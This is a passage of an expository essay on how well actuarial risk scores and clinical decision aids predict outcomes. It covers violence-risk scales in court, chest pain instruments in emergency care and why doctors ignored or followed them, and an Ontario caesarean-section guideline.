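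In 2013 Hart and Cooke used the correct formula on a new scale they had built from 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom were later investigated, charged or convicted for another sexual offence. The resulting confidence intervals were so wide that they overlapped for nearly everyone. Imrey and Dawid accept that these are real confidence intervals, but for the average risk of people who share a score, and they attribute the width to the tiny sample. Such intervals narrow with more data. The result was a good reason to distrust a scale based on only 16 reoffenders, but it did not reveal a flaw in risk scales in general.

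The argument still affected practice. In 2014 two forensic psychologists, Gregory DeClue and Denis Zavodny, cited Hart and Cooke when they advised colleagues not to report estimates of individual risk. This reason rested on a mathematical mistake, though there may be good reasons to leave such an estimate out of a court report.

### Deciding about one person

The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman thought the dispute had confused predicting an outcome with deciding what to do. In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (2015), he imagines two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies. Their brother draws a penny from a jar, and they bet on whether it came from the Denver mint. One sister sets the price of a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver penny, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. After 618 draws, the number of Denver pennies from each jar matches the number of reoffenders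 in the corresponding VRAG category.

Jar 4 has produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, so Mary charges about 17 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver. Kathy would gain by selling her tickets if she set the price higher, and by buying them if she set it lower. Mary doesn't know whether the next penny is from Denver, and she isn't trying to predict it. If she decided that group data have no bearing on a single penny and priced every ticket at 50 cents, Kathy would buy tickets on jar 8, where 76% of the draws were Denver pennies, and sell tickets on jar 2, where 8% were. Kathy would make an average of about 26 cents per ticket on jar 8 and 42 cents per ticket on jar 2.

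Group rates matter even though a court, unlike a bettor who plays hundreds of times, decides about a particular person once. Grove and Meehl had already made this point with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, choosing between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner will never play again, but nobody would tell him that the choice makes no difference. They also imagine a physician who recommends an operation and, when the patient asks how often it works and how often people die of it, answers that the patient is unique and should not want to be a statistic. Few patients would accept that answer. The physician cannot say which group this patient will end up in, so the rates are the best information available.

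The same reasoning applies to offenders. Suppose a probation service has one place in an intensive supervision programme that halves the chance of a violent offence. One candidate is in VRAG category 2, with a risk of 8%, and the other is in category 8, with a risk of 76%. The n = 1 intervals for the two men, 0% to 83% and 12% to 99%, overlap almost completely, which might suggest tossing a coin. But consider 100 such pairs:

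- If the service always supervises the man from category 8, it can expect about 46 violent offenders among the 200 men.
- If it tosses a coin each time, it can expect about 63.
- If it always supervises the man from category 2, it can expect about 80.

If neither man were supervised, the man from category 8 would reoffend and the other would not in about 70 of the 100 pairs. The reverse would happen in about two. The service will sometimes choose wrongly, and it will never know either man's individual risk, but it has no better policy unless it learns more about them.

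Uncertainty about a group's rate matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Some American laws allow the state to detain a sex offender after his sentence if he is likely to offend again, and some courts read "likely" as more than 50%. The forensic psychologist Richard Elwood has proposed requiring the estimate to exceed the threshold by a margin of error. If a court applied that rule to the VRAG, the result for someone in category 7, where 55% reoffended, would depend on how the interval was calculated. The interval starts at 44% when calculated from that category alone, which would rule out detention, and at 53% when calculated using the trend across categories, which would allow it.

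Mossman and Sellke hold that a court should follow the best estimate, even if the threshold lies inside the interval. This minimises expected harm, provided the court has set the threshold correctly. A legislature that considers wrongful detention worse than wrongful release can protect people by raising the threshold. This is more direct because Elwood's margin would shrink as researchers collected more data, even if detention remained just as harmful.

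### The reference class problem

In a later exchange, Hart and colleagues pointed to a better argument, which concerns the choice of reference class. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008), in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, defended the VRAG, which they had helped develop, and cited Grove and Meehl in support. Hart and colleagues replied that Grove and Meehl themselves had called the choice of reference class "a real problem, not a fallacious objection".

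The problem is that everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Grove and Meehl used Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. An actuary could start with the death rate for white men of 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raised the figure, walking five miles a day and having given up smoking lowered it, and an enlarged heart chamber raised it again. Each figure was a correct rate for some group of men, but none was uniquely Meehl's.

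The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended judging an individual case by the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable rate. But groups shrink fast as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 subgroups, more than the number of offenders in the VRAG's data. Because stability is a matter of degree, two assessors could reasonably stop adding facts at different points. Two validated scales can also put the same person into different risk groups, and there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them.

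Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether any definition of probability gives one person a single true risk, and concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. His example is Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. If Karl has failed 10% of his other exams and 40% of students fail statistics, both numbers are relevant, but neither is his true risk. A good forecast would somehow combine them, but it would still depend on what the forecaster knew.

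He does not conclude that assessors should stop giving numbers. To assess a prisoner for parole, he would consider everything he knew about the man and others like him, then name the odds at which he would bet on a violent offence. Others could then check his forecasts as a set. Of the people to whom he gave a 30% risk, about 30% should reoffend, and the match should also hold within any subgroup that someone could pick out using the same information. Checking subgroups can reveal errors that the overall average hides. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain will be right on average, even though it rains on either all or none of the odd-numbered days.

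Dawid shows that two forecasters who use the same information and pass all such tests must converge on the same forecasts as the number of cases grows without limit. The proof does not determine the risk for any one person. It also allows two forecasters with different information to give the same man different risks that are both valid.

An assessor must therefore choose how much information to use. Using more facts can help forecasts distinguish between people, but it also makes the forecasts harder to get right and to check. Dawid thinks that courts may do well to rely on a few simple facts and that a law could list them. The list would be partly arbitrary, but public and the same for everyone. A psychiatrist who relies on experience also compares the prisoner with a reference class, the patients she remembers, but nobody else can inspect it. The reference class problem is a good reason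 to be modest about any single number, but not to prefer her judgment to the scale.

### New populations and fairness

As with the Leeds program, a risk scale's probabilities estimated in one place can be wrong in another. Mossman notes that studies of several scales have found different reoffending rates for the same score in different places. He finds this unsurprising because violence depends partly on social and economic conditions.

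How much this matters depends on the decision. A scale often still ranks people correctly when its rates are wrong, so the service with one supervision place could go on using it. A court that must decide whether a man's risk exceeds 50% needs an accurate rate, and a figure of 55% from another country or decade is weak evidence that it does.

Harris and colleagues reply that more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related scale, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, found large predictive effects. They also report that reoffending rates mostly did not differ significantly from the published ones. That is substantial evidence, but independent researchers have been less positive. Imrey and Dawid cite one meta-analysis of risk scales with mixed results and another that found signs that a scale's developers tend to report better results than other researchers do, which is known as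 authorship bias.

Hart and colleagues also cited Grove's 136 studies against the scales. They pointed out that formulas had clearly beaten clinicians in fewer than half of them, and compared relying on a formula in one serious case to betting heavily on a coin toss. But the two methods tied in nearly all of the other studies, so choosing the formula over the clinician offers far better odds than a coin toss.

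The fairness objection applies even if the rates are accurate. If a court detained all 29 people in VRAG category 8, it would prevent 22 of them from reoffending and lock up seven who would have harmed nobody. Those seven could never prove it, because they would be in custody. Many of the facts scales use are also about the past. Static-99 does not include employment, drinking or family ties, so a man who has found work and stopped drinking gets the same score as before. Some of the facts scales use may also reflect earlier discrimination, for instance by the police. Mossman defends the mathematics but shares the moral discomfort about locking people up on principles that suit a betting game.

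These are reasons to limit what a score can justify. They are much stronger against detention than against an offer of extra help, and they apply equally to a psychiatrist's opinion, which can also reflect prejudice and lead to the detention of harmless people. Someone can accept all of them and still agree that 76% is a better guide than no number. Critics may also be right that a scale's estimate does not apply to a particular person. Under the broken-leg exception, for example, it would not apply to a man whose paralysis makes an attack physically impossible.

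### Group data in court

Under *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, judges in federal courts and many state courts ask whether an expert's method is testable, has a known error rate and has been peer reviewed. Researchers have measured the error rates of the VRAG and Static-99 many times, but Hart and Cooke argued that the scales should fail this test because nobody knows the margin of error for an individual.

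Daniel Krauss and Nicholas Scurich found that courts admit unstructured clinical judgment more readily than actuarial assessments, although the assessments are more accurate (cited in Duggan and Sarkar, 2026, *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*). Opposing lawyers can attack an error rate that an expert reports, but a psychiatrist who has never counted her errors gives them no such figure.

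In 2014, the legal scholars David Faigman and Christopher Slobogin and the psychologist John Monahan proposed a way to organise such testimony. By Duggan and Sarkar's account, they separate framework evidence, which is about people in general, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the general findings to the person in the case. A researcher might testify about how common violence is among people with schizophrenia, and a clinician might testify about whether schizophrenia contributed to this defendant's violence. A court can admit both kinds, or admit only the framework evidence and leave the judge or jury to apply it.

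Expert testimony that applies a general claim to one person has little scientific basis without evidence for that claim, yet courts have sometimes admitted it. In *Zamora v. State*, a 1978 Florida case, the defendant blamed a killing on the violence he had watched on screen. The court excluded an expert's testimony on the general effects of watching such violence but admitted another expert's testimony on how it had affected the defendant.

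The best-known ruling on risk scores and sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence because the scores came from group data, and that he could not check their accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

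The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores along with other information, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required judges to explain what other factors supported their sentences. It also ordered that presentence reports containing the scores include written warnings, one of which is that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

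That warning is an official version of the group-to-individual objection. It is true in the sense that no score can show which members of a group will reoffend. But a judge could easily take it to mean that the score has no bearing on the defendant, which is false, and no report includes a warning that a probation officer's impression has the same limitation. More usefully, the court also required judges to be told that the company had not disclosed how it calculates the scores, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who gave a score less weight for those reasons would be responding to defects that better data or more openness could fix.

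### The debate in 2026

Duggan and Sarkar, two forensic psychiatrists, accept that risk scales predict violence better than clinical opinion does. They do not repeat the argument from Wilson's formula, but they still regard applying group figures to an individual as an unsolved problem, and they offer several remedies. One is Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a probability and revises it as she learns more. They suggest that this tailors the risk to the individual rather than the group, but it does so only by moving to a narrower group. If a man in VRAG category 5 starts at 35% and the assessor learns that he has stopped drinking, she has to rely on what happened to other people who stopped to work out how far to lower the figure.

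Duggan and Sarkar also appeal to tacit knowledge, the skill that clinicians acquire through long training and cannot fully put into words. They are answering a 2014 paper by Dawid, Faigman and the statistician Stephen Fienberg, which described experts' conclusions about particular cases as "little more than educated guesses". Duggan and Sarkar present no data showing that tacit knowledge improves predictions of violence, and the clinicians in Grove's studies presumably had it too. Mossman argues that anyone who wants to adjust a scale's estimate should have to show that the adjustments improve it. Imrey and Dawid agree that only evidence can settle the matter, though they warn that a fair comparison would be hard to design.

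Duggan and Sarkar make a stronger case about explaining violence than about predicting it. Courts often ask whether a defendant's illness caused his offence, which is hard to determine from group rates. Suppose 4% of people with some disorder commit a violent offence, compared with 2% of otherwise identical people without it. If the disorder never prevents violence, it caused half of the offences in the first group. But it might instead have stopped the 2% who would have offended without it and caused all of the offences that did occur. The rates are the same in both cases, so the chance that the disorder caused a given defendant's offence could be anything from 50% to 100%. To narrow this range, an expert needs evidence about the defendant, such as what he believed at the time and what witnesses saw him do.

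## Chest pain instruments that emergency doctors did not use

In the 1980s, researchers gave emergency doctors a formula's estimate of each chest pain patient's risk while the patient was still waiting, and recorded what the doctors did next. Most of the studies that Grove and Meehl pooled did not test what experts do when they can see a formula's answer.

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to decide where to send them. The cause may be indigestion or a strained muscle, or it may be acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Acute ischemia includes both heart attacks and unstable angina, which is a warning sign of a heart attack. The doctor can send the patient to a coronary care unit, to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor, or home. A coronary care unit can treat a heart that suddenly loses its rhythm, but its beds are scarce and expensive. *Making Decisions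 About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997) reported that more than half of the patients American hospitals admitted with chest pain did not have acute ischemia. Coronary care units were admitting about 1.5 million patients a year.

### How the instruments estimate risk

Michael Pozen and his colleagues considered 57 facts about emergency patients and built a formula from the seven that best predicted acute ischemia. Four come from the patient's history: whether they have chest pain, whether it is their main complaint, whether they have had a heart attack before, and whether they use nitroglycerin for chest pain. The other three are abnormalities on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, gave doctors a pocket card with the formula's results,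 some of which appear below. "Marked ECG changes" means that two parts of the tracing, the ST segment and the T wave, are clearly abnormal.

| Patient | No earlier heart attack or nitroglycerin use | One of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain, no ECG changes | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| No chest pain, marked ECG changes | 39% | 51% | 62% |
| Chest pain as main complaint, no ECG changes | 19% | 27% | 37% |
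| Chest pain as main complaint, marked ECG changes | 78% | 85% | 90% |

The formula is a logistic regression, in which each fact about the patient multiplies the odds of ischemia by a fixed amount. The odds are the probability of ischemia divided by the probability of no ischemia. An earlier heart attack multiplies them by about 1.6, and marked ECG changes multiply them by about 15. For a patient with a 19% risk, marked ECG changes would raise the odds from 0.23 to about 3.5, a risk of 78%.

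Lee Goldman and his colleagues instead used recursive partitioning to produce a flow chart. In this method, a computer finds the fact that best separates patients with heart attacks from the rest, divides the patients by it, and repeats this within each group. The Goldman protocol predicts only heart attacks, whereas Pozen's instrument also covers unstable angina. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982) reported that doctors' judgment combined with an early version of the protocol correctly cleared 77% of patients without heart attacks, compared with 67% for judgment alone, and did not miss more heart attacks.

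In *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*, Goldman, Cook and colleagues (1988) tested a later version on 4,770 patients at six hospitals. Among patients with heart attacks, the protocol identified 88.0%, and doctors sent 87.8% to coronary care. Among the other patients, the protocol classified 74% as not having a heart attack, and doctors kept 71% out of coronary care. Following the protocol in every case would have reduced needless coronary care admissions by 11.5%. That is a small advantage, and the comparison could not show whether doctors would make better decisions if they had the protocol.

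### The six-hospital trial

Pozen's team tested their instrument in a 1984 trial at six hospitals. A research assistant used a programmable calculator to work out each patient's probability of acute ischemia and gave it to the emergency doctor, who was free to ignore it. Coronary care admissions fell by 30% among patients without acute ischemia, with no significant increase in missed cases. The team estimated that general use would prevent 250,000 unnecessary admissions a year.

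At least one emergency doctor was uneasy about the result and wrote to the journal (*Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices*, 1984) that the rate of missed diagnoses was 3.3% with the instrument and 2.5% without it. The doctor took this to mean that ten more heart attack patients among the 1,288 in the instrument group had gone home. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.5 percentage points fewer missed diagnoses to 2.1 points more. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trial could not rule out some harm.

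Doctors did seem to have something to learn from the instrument. McNutt and Selker asked 86 doctors to estimate the risk in three cases (*How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?*, 1988). In one case, the instrument put the probability of ischemia at 19%, while the doctors' average estimate was 46%.

### Pittsburgh without a research assistant

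Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tried Pozen's instrument at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where the emergency staff had to do the calculation themselves on a worksheet that took 30 to 60 seconds. In the first phase, patients had to give written consent, and the researchers randomized whether the worksheet included the table for working out the probability. Staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6%. The researchers then dropped the consent form and the randomization, cut their presence to a weekly visit, and left the forms in a dispenser for doctors to use as they wished. Doctors used them for two of the next 71 eligible patients, or 2.8%.

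The fall in use is smaller than it looks, because about half of the first 58 worksheets had no table. Doctors therefore saw a calculated risk for only about 6% of eligible patients even in the first phase. The evidence is stronger that use was very low throughout, including when the form was within reach and nobody had to ask for consent.

Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. None thought it gave them new information, and none wanted to keep it. Only one considered the time it took a problem, although doctors who had hardly used the worksheet may have minded more.

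These doctors were not clearly wrong not to use the instrument. It remained accurate in Pittsburgh, where its average predicted risk was 52.5% for patients who had ischemia and 28.1% for those who did not. But the evidence from their own hospital that it improved decisions was weak. Among patients whom doctors suspected of having ischemia and put in monitored beds, 39% turned out not to have it when the worksheet had no table and 25% when it had one. The numbers were so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

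### Stickers, pocket cards and printed probabilities

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether doctors would use a risk estimate if somebody else did the calculation. Their trial of the Goldman protocol included 1,921 patients at an urban teaching hospital. In each of six cycles, doctors received risk estimates and recommendations for five weeks and nothing for another five. The information came on flowsheets and stickers, without any conversation with the researchers. Doctors admitted 52% of patients in the weeks with estimates and 51% in the weeks without, and sent 10% to coronary care in both. Costs and lengths of stay hardly differed.

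The coronary care result is weaker evidence than it seems. If doctors had followed the protocol perfectly and achieved the 11.5% reduction that Goldman and colleagues projected, a coronary care rate of 10% would have fallen by only about one percentage point. With some 960 patients in each group, chance could move the difference by almost three points either way. The overall admission rate had more room to fall, but it did not fall either.

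Green and Mehr's experiment failed because doctors had cut coronary care admissions before it began and were already identifying heart attacks about as well as Pozen's instrument could. In 1984 and 1985, doctors in training at a rural hospital had put 90% of patients with suspected ischemia in coronary care. In November 1987, Green presented this record at a department meeting and explained the instrument. The rate was 56% in the six months before July 1988, when the researchers began handing out the pocket cards and withdrawing them in alternate weeks. Doctors then chose coronary care for 57% of patients in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them.

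Green and Mehr think the doctors had learned which factors to look at. Months later, the doctors could name the factors but could not recall the probabilities on the card. Simple rules based on these factors, such as choosing coronary care if more than two of the seven were present, also worked as well as the formula. This fits the earlier finding that exact weights often matter little. If Green and Mehr are right, doctors who do not use the card may still benefit from the research behind it.

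The researchers cannot be sure that the talk caused the change. They had no admission figures for the 26 months between September 1985 and the talk, and new trainees had arrived in that time. After the talk, senior colleagues often questioned doubtful coronary care admissions at department meetings, so the trainees may also have been responding to criticism. But private doctors at the same hospital kept using coronary care at the old rate, which makes a general change in the hospital's practice less likely.

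Meanwhile, the developers of Pozen's instrument tried to make it more convenient. They replaced an ECG sign that doctors had found hard to judge and built the formula into the ECG machine. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), by Harry Selker and colleagues, reported a trial of this new version with 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. The machine either printed the probability on the ECG or left it off.

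The gains were clearest when unsupervised trainees saw patients without ischemia. The trainees sent 56% of these patients home when they had the instrument's probability and 45% when they did not, and their coronary care admissions fell from 14% to 10%. In hospitals with many coronary care beds and few other monitored beds, coronary care admissions fell from 15% to 12%, which could be due to chance. Doctors correctly admitted 96% of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina, with or without the instrument. Because the gains depended on the type of hospital and doctor, the trial supports using ACI-TIPI to help inexperienced doctors more strongly than it supports the projected national reduction of 200,000 hospital stays.

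### Why doctors ignored the estimates

Corey and Merenstein calculated that the 30% reduction in the six-hospital trial amounted to a changed decision for about one chest pain patient in 16. A doctor who saw four such patients a week would change about one decision a month by using the instrument. She would not know which one, because a patient who avoids coronary care and stays well looks just like one who never needed it. No individual doctor could see the benefit by remembering her patients, though a hospital could see it by counting admissions over a year. This helps explain how the Pittsburgh doctors could find the instrument useless even if it worked.

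The instrument's mistakes were easier to notice. It could give the same probability to a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress and to one with an old, harmless abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction. After doctors in Pittsburgh saw an error like this, they trusted the instrument less with later patients, a reaction psychologists have since studied in the laboratory. In a commentary printed with the Pittsburgh study, Stephen Gehlbach asked whether such errors justified rejecting the instrument, since every diagnostic method makes them. They were a poor reason to reject it, because a doctor who can see a heart attack on the ECG can override the instrument for that patient. The instrument was most useful for borderline patients, and an obvious error in a clear case is weak evidence about its accuracy with them.

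Gehlbach also suspected that doctors felt threatened by formulas because they competed with the doctors' own reasoning. Doctors welcomed new scanners and laboratory tests, by contrast, often on weak evidence. He offered no data for this explanation, but it fits the ones Grove and Meehl gave for resistance among psychologists.

Doctors also have good reason to fear a missed heart attack more than a needless admission. A doctor who considers a missed case 50 times as bad should admit anyone whose risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The lowest figure on Pozen's chart is 4%, or 19% for patients whose main complaint is chest pain, so the instrument could never give her a reason to send a patient home. It might still help her choose between coronary care and an ordinary monitored bed.

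Some of that caution serves the patient. According to *Impact of a chest-pain guideline on clinical decision-making* (Boufous, Jalaludin and colleagues, 2003), patients who go home with an undetected heart attack are four times as likely to die as those who are admitted. Legal risk is another reason to admit, and NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, describes it as a frequent one when heart trouble is suspected. The family of a patient who dies at home may sue, but few people sue over an unnecessary night on a monitor. A doctor who overrides an aid for this reason protects herself but burdens the patient and whoever pays the bill.

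It is hard to establish how much legal risk contributes. Pearson, Goldman and Orav (1995), in *Triage decisions for emergency department patients with chest pain*, gave doctors at one hospital a short questionnaire about their attitudes to risk. Those most willing to take risks admitted 31% of their chest pain patients, and those least willing admitted 53%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The doctors all faced the same courts, so the law cannot explain why they differed, although it may have made all of them more cautious. Gehlbach also described interviews with trainees who had ordered skull X-rays against published criteria. The trainees mentioned pressure from patients and colleagues, habit and disagreement with the criteria, but fear of lawsuits was not an issue.

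There is better evidence that doctors resist advice to do less, whatever their motive. Boufous and colleagues studied a Sydney hospital that introduced a one-page chest pain flow chart, backed by senior doctors, teaching sessions and monthly feedback. The share of decisions that agreed with the chart rose from 68% to 81%. Most of this change came from reducing undertreatment, as the share of patients receiving too little care fell from 20% to 10%, while the share receiving too much fell only from 12% to 10%. Total admissions rose. Like the eight-hospital study of the Leeds program, this was only a before-and-after comparison. Still, these doctors readily accepted a decision aid whose advice was mostly to admit more people, whereas the Pozen and Goldman instruments mostly recommended admitting fewer.

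### The HEART score and the HEART Pathway

Later aids used a better blood test, which measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The HEART score gives zero, one or two points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG, age, risk factors such as smoking, and troponin. A total of three or less means low risk. The doctors who devised the score chose the items and points from clinical experience, without fitting a regression. The HEART Pathway adds a second troponin test three hours after the first. If both tests are normal, it recommends sending low-risk patients home without further heart tests.

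In a trial with 282 patients at a North Carolina hospital, doctors sent home early 40% of the patients assigned to a diagnostic pathway for chest pain and 18% of the others. None of the patients who went home early died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart within 30 days. *Adherence to an Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain* (Mahler, Riley and colleagues, 2016) reports that doctors departed from the pathway for 28 of the 141 patients assigned to it, or 20%. They gave 19 low-risk patients extra tests or a hospital bed, and sent nine high-risk patients home without the recommended tests. Together, these departures led to a net increase of ten admissions.

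None of the 28 patients had a cardiac event, but this does not show that the overrides were harmless or justified. The 19 low-risk patients gained nothing measurable from the extra care, since no low-risk patient in the trial had an event. The nine high-risk patients may have avoided events by chance. About 11% of all high-risk patients in the trial had an event, and at that rate there is a 36% chance that none of nine patients would have one.

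A larger Dutch trial showed that doctors can use an aid almost every time and still change little. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, studied 3,648 patients at nine hospitals. All nine began with usual care, and every six weeks one more, chosen at random, switched to the HEART score. After the switch, doctors calculated the score for 97% of patients. Cardiac events did not increase by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. But early discharges did not increase significantly, and the estimated saving of €197 per patient could have been due to chance.

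The likely reason is that doctors did not follow the advice for 41% of low-risk patients. They mostly kept these patients under observation for longer, admitted them or repeated the troponin test. In 55% of these cases the doctors gave no reason, and in 24% they cited intuition. In the rest, they thought another diagnosis more likely or had practical difficulties. No doctor recorded fear of lawsuits as a reason, though it could explain some of the cases where no reason was given. The 41% figure also reflects a strict standard, because the Dutch protocol counted a second troponin test as non-adherence, whereas the HEART Pathway requires one.

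Some of the Dutch doctors' overrides seem to have been well chosen. Of the 67 low-risk patients they admitted to hospital, seven (about 10%) had cardiac ischemia, compared with ten of the 715 patients in the whole low-risk group (1.4%). This comparison exaggerates the doctors' skill, because hospitals look harder for ischemia in patients they admit and some admissions may have followed an abnormal second test. Even so, the doctors do not seem to have admitted patients at random, and a rule that forbade such overrides might have sent some of the seven home. But the extra observation and testing, which involved four times as many patients, cannot all be called well chosen.

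About 2% of the Dutch low-risk patients had a cardiac event within six weeks, at the upper end of the 1% to 2% that emergency doctors tend to consider acceptable. Protocols with repeated troponin tests do better. Mark and colleagues (2021) report that with two well-validated ones, the HEART Pathway and EDACS-ADP, more than 99% of low-risk patients have no major cardiac event in the next 30 to 45 days. The American College of Emergency Physicians now advises against routine heart testing for low-risk patients. This may also reduce the legal risk of sending them home, since doctors can cite their profession's policy.

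Hill, Yang and colleagues studied Canadian hospitals in *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments*. They describe accelerated diagnostic protocols as mainstream since hospitals adopted more sensitive troponin tests, but note that researchers still know little about how closely clinicians follow the protocols their departments have adopted. The tests probably did much to make the protocols acceptable. The Pittsburgh doctors had complained that Pozen's instrument gave them no new information, and it did only recombine facts they had already collected, whereas a troponin result is a new fact about the patient.

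## A caesarean guideline that doctors accepted and did not follow

The chest pain doctors in Pittsburgh said openly that the instrument was no use to them. Obstetricians in Ontario said they agreed with a national guideline on caesarean sections, but then changed their practice very little.

Caesareans in the province had risen from 16.5 per 100 births in 1979 to 18.7 in 1982. About two-thirds of the rise came from women who had already had a caesarean, whose doctors often feared that the old scar would tear during labour. In June 1986 a Canadian consensus conference recommended fewer caesareans, and several professional bodies endorsed its statement. The statement covered women with a previous caesarean and women whose baby was breech (bottom or feet first). For many women with a previous caesarean, the alternative to another was a trial of labour, an attempt at vaginal birth with surgery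 available if it goes badly.

### What obstetricians said and what hospitals recorded

Jonathan Lomas and his colleagues surveyed Ontario's hospitals and obstetricians before and after the guideline appeared and compared the answers with hospital discharge records. In *Do practice guidelines guide practice?* (1989), they reported that 87% to 94% of obstetricians knew of the guideline and 82.5% to 85% agreed with it. A third said they had changed their practice because of it. The obstetricians also reported that their caesarean rate among women who had already had one had fallen from 72.2% to 61.1%.

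Hospital records showed caesarean rates 15% to 49% higher than the obstetricians reported, and only a slight change from the earlier upward trend. Even with the smallest gap, a reported rate of 61% would mean a true rate of about 70%, close to what obstetricians had reported before the guideline. An obstetrician could have given such an answer honestly if she remembered the trials of labour she had allowed but had never counted her caesareans. If she believed she had already changed, though, she would have had little reason to change further.

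The obstetricians' agreement with the guideline also meant less than it seemed to, because only 67% of their answers about its content were correct. Domnick Pierre, Vayda and colleagues (1991), in *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement*, found that the wrong answers tended to be more cautious than the guideline. Some obstetricians may therefore have been agreeing with a milder guideline than the real one.

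Caesarean rates are an imperfect measure of adherence because they include women who declined a trial of labour and women whose trial ended in surgery. At two hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, doctors offered a trial of labour 93% more often in 1990 than in 1982, but the repeat caesarean rate fell by only 15%. Doctors could therefore have followed the guideline more often without much change in the recorded rates, but that would not explain why obstetricians reported lower caesarean rates than their hospitals recorded.

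### Knowledge, attitudes and circumstances

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 120 surveys of doctors and sorted the barriers it found into seven types. Two concern knowledge, four concern attitudes, and one concerns external circumstances. The table compares these results with the evidence from Ontario.

| Barrier | Median share of doctors affected | Ontario |
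|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: unaware of the guideline | 54.5% | 6% to 13% of obstetricians |
| Knowledge: unfamiliar with its content | 56.5% | A third of answers wrong |
| Attitude: disagreement | No median (range 1% to 91%) | 15% to 17.5% did not say they agreed |
| Attitude: doubt about being able to carry it out | 13% | Possible, if trials of labour were hard to introduce |
| Attitude: doubt that it will work | 26% | Unknown |
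| Attitude: habit | 42% | Likely, as rates stayed close to their earlier trend |
| Circumstances | No median | Facilities adequate; lawsuits, income, convenience and patients' wishes all possible |

The medians come from different surveys about different guidelines, so they cannot show which barrier matters most. Of the 120 surveys, 70 covered only one type of barrier. If a survey had measured only whether Ontario's obstetricians had heard of the guideline, the guideline would have looked successful.

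Domnick Pierre and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals lacked the facilities for a trial of labour or had policies that unduly restricted it, so they ruled this out as an explanation. When they gave obstetricians hypothetical cases, most of the answers favoured considering a trial of labour. Doctors may have acted differently in practice because they saw their own patients as more complicated than the ones on paper, a version of the claim that a guideline does not fit the individual. The researchers also suggested fear of lawsuits, patients' preferences, and the convenience and income that a planned operation offers. Their data could not separate these causes.

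Those with power over the obstetricians gave them little reason to change. In *Retailing Research*, Lomas (1993) describes an implicit bargain in which provincial governments paid the bills and left medicine to doctors. Even under public pressure over caesareans, the provinces set up committees in which doctors had a large say, and avoided imposing financial penalties. Lomas argues that sending doctors a good summary of the research is necessary but not sufficient, because colleagues, patients, administrators and fees also influence them.

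### Respected colleagues and audits

Lomas and his colleagues tested one of those influences in a trial involving 76 doctors at 16 Ontario community hospitals. Lundgren, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)*, describe what each group of hospitals did:

- In the control group, doctors received the guideline once by post, in January 1988, with a letter urging them to follow it.
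- In the audit and feedback group, each department agreed on criteria for repeat caesareans. Auditors compared the records of every woman with a previous caesarean against the criteria, and the whole department discussed the results every three months.
- In the opinion leader group, a respected local doctor sent colleagues a binder about the guideline and further sheets on their likely concerns, hosted a meeting with an expert, and kept up informal contact with them for a year.

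Over 24 months, 25% of the women with a previous caesarean gave birth vaginally in the opinion leader group, compared with 14% in the control group and 12% in the audit group. Trials of labour were 46% more common in the opinion leader group than in the control group, and the overall caesarean rate fell only in the opinion leader group. The researchers found no harm to patients from the change.

The control group also received the guideline, so the gain came from something else. The trial cannot separate the opinion leaders' own influence from the effects of the extra written material and outside speaker they provided. The sample was also small, with sixteen hospitals split into three groups, and even in the best group three-quarters of the women had another caesarean.

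Reviews by outsiders achieved less. Lundgren and colleagues also describe a programme in New York State in which teams of doctors and nurses visited 45 hospitals, examined records and made recommendations. Vaginal births after a caesarean rose by 14.6% at those hospitals and by 12.7% at 120 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

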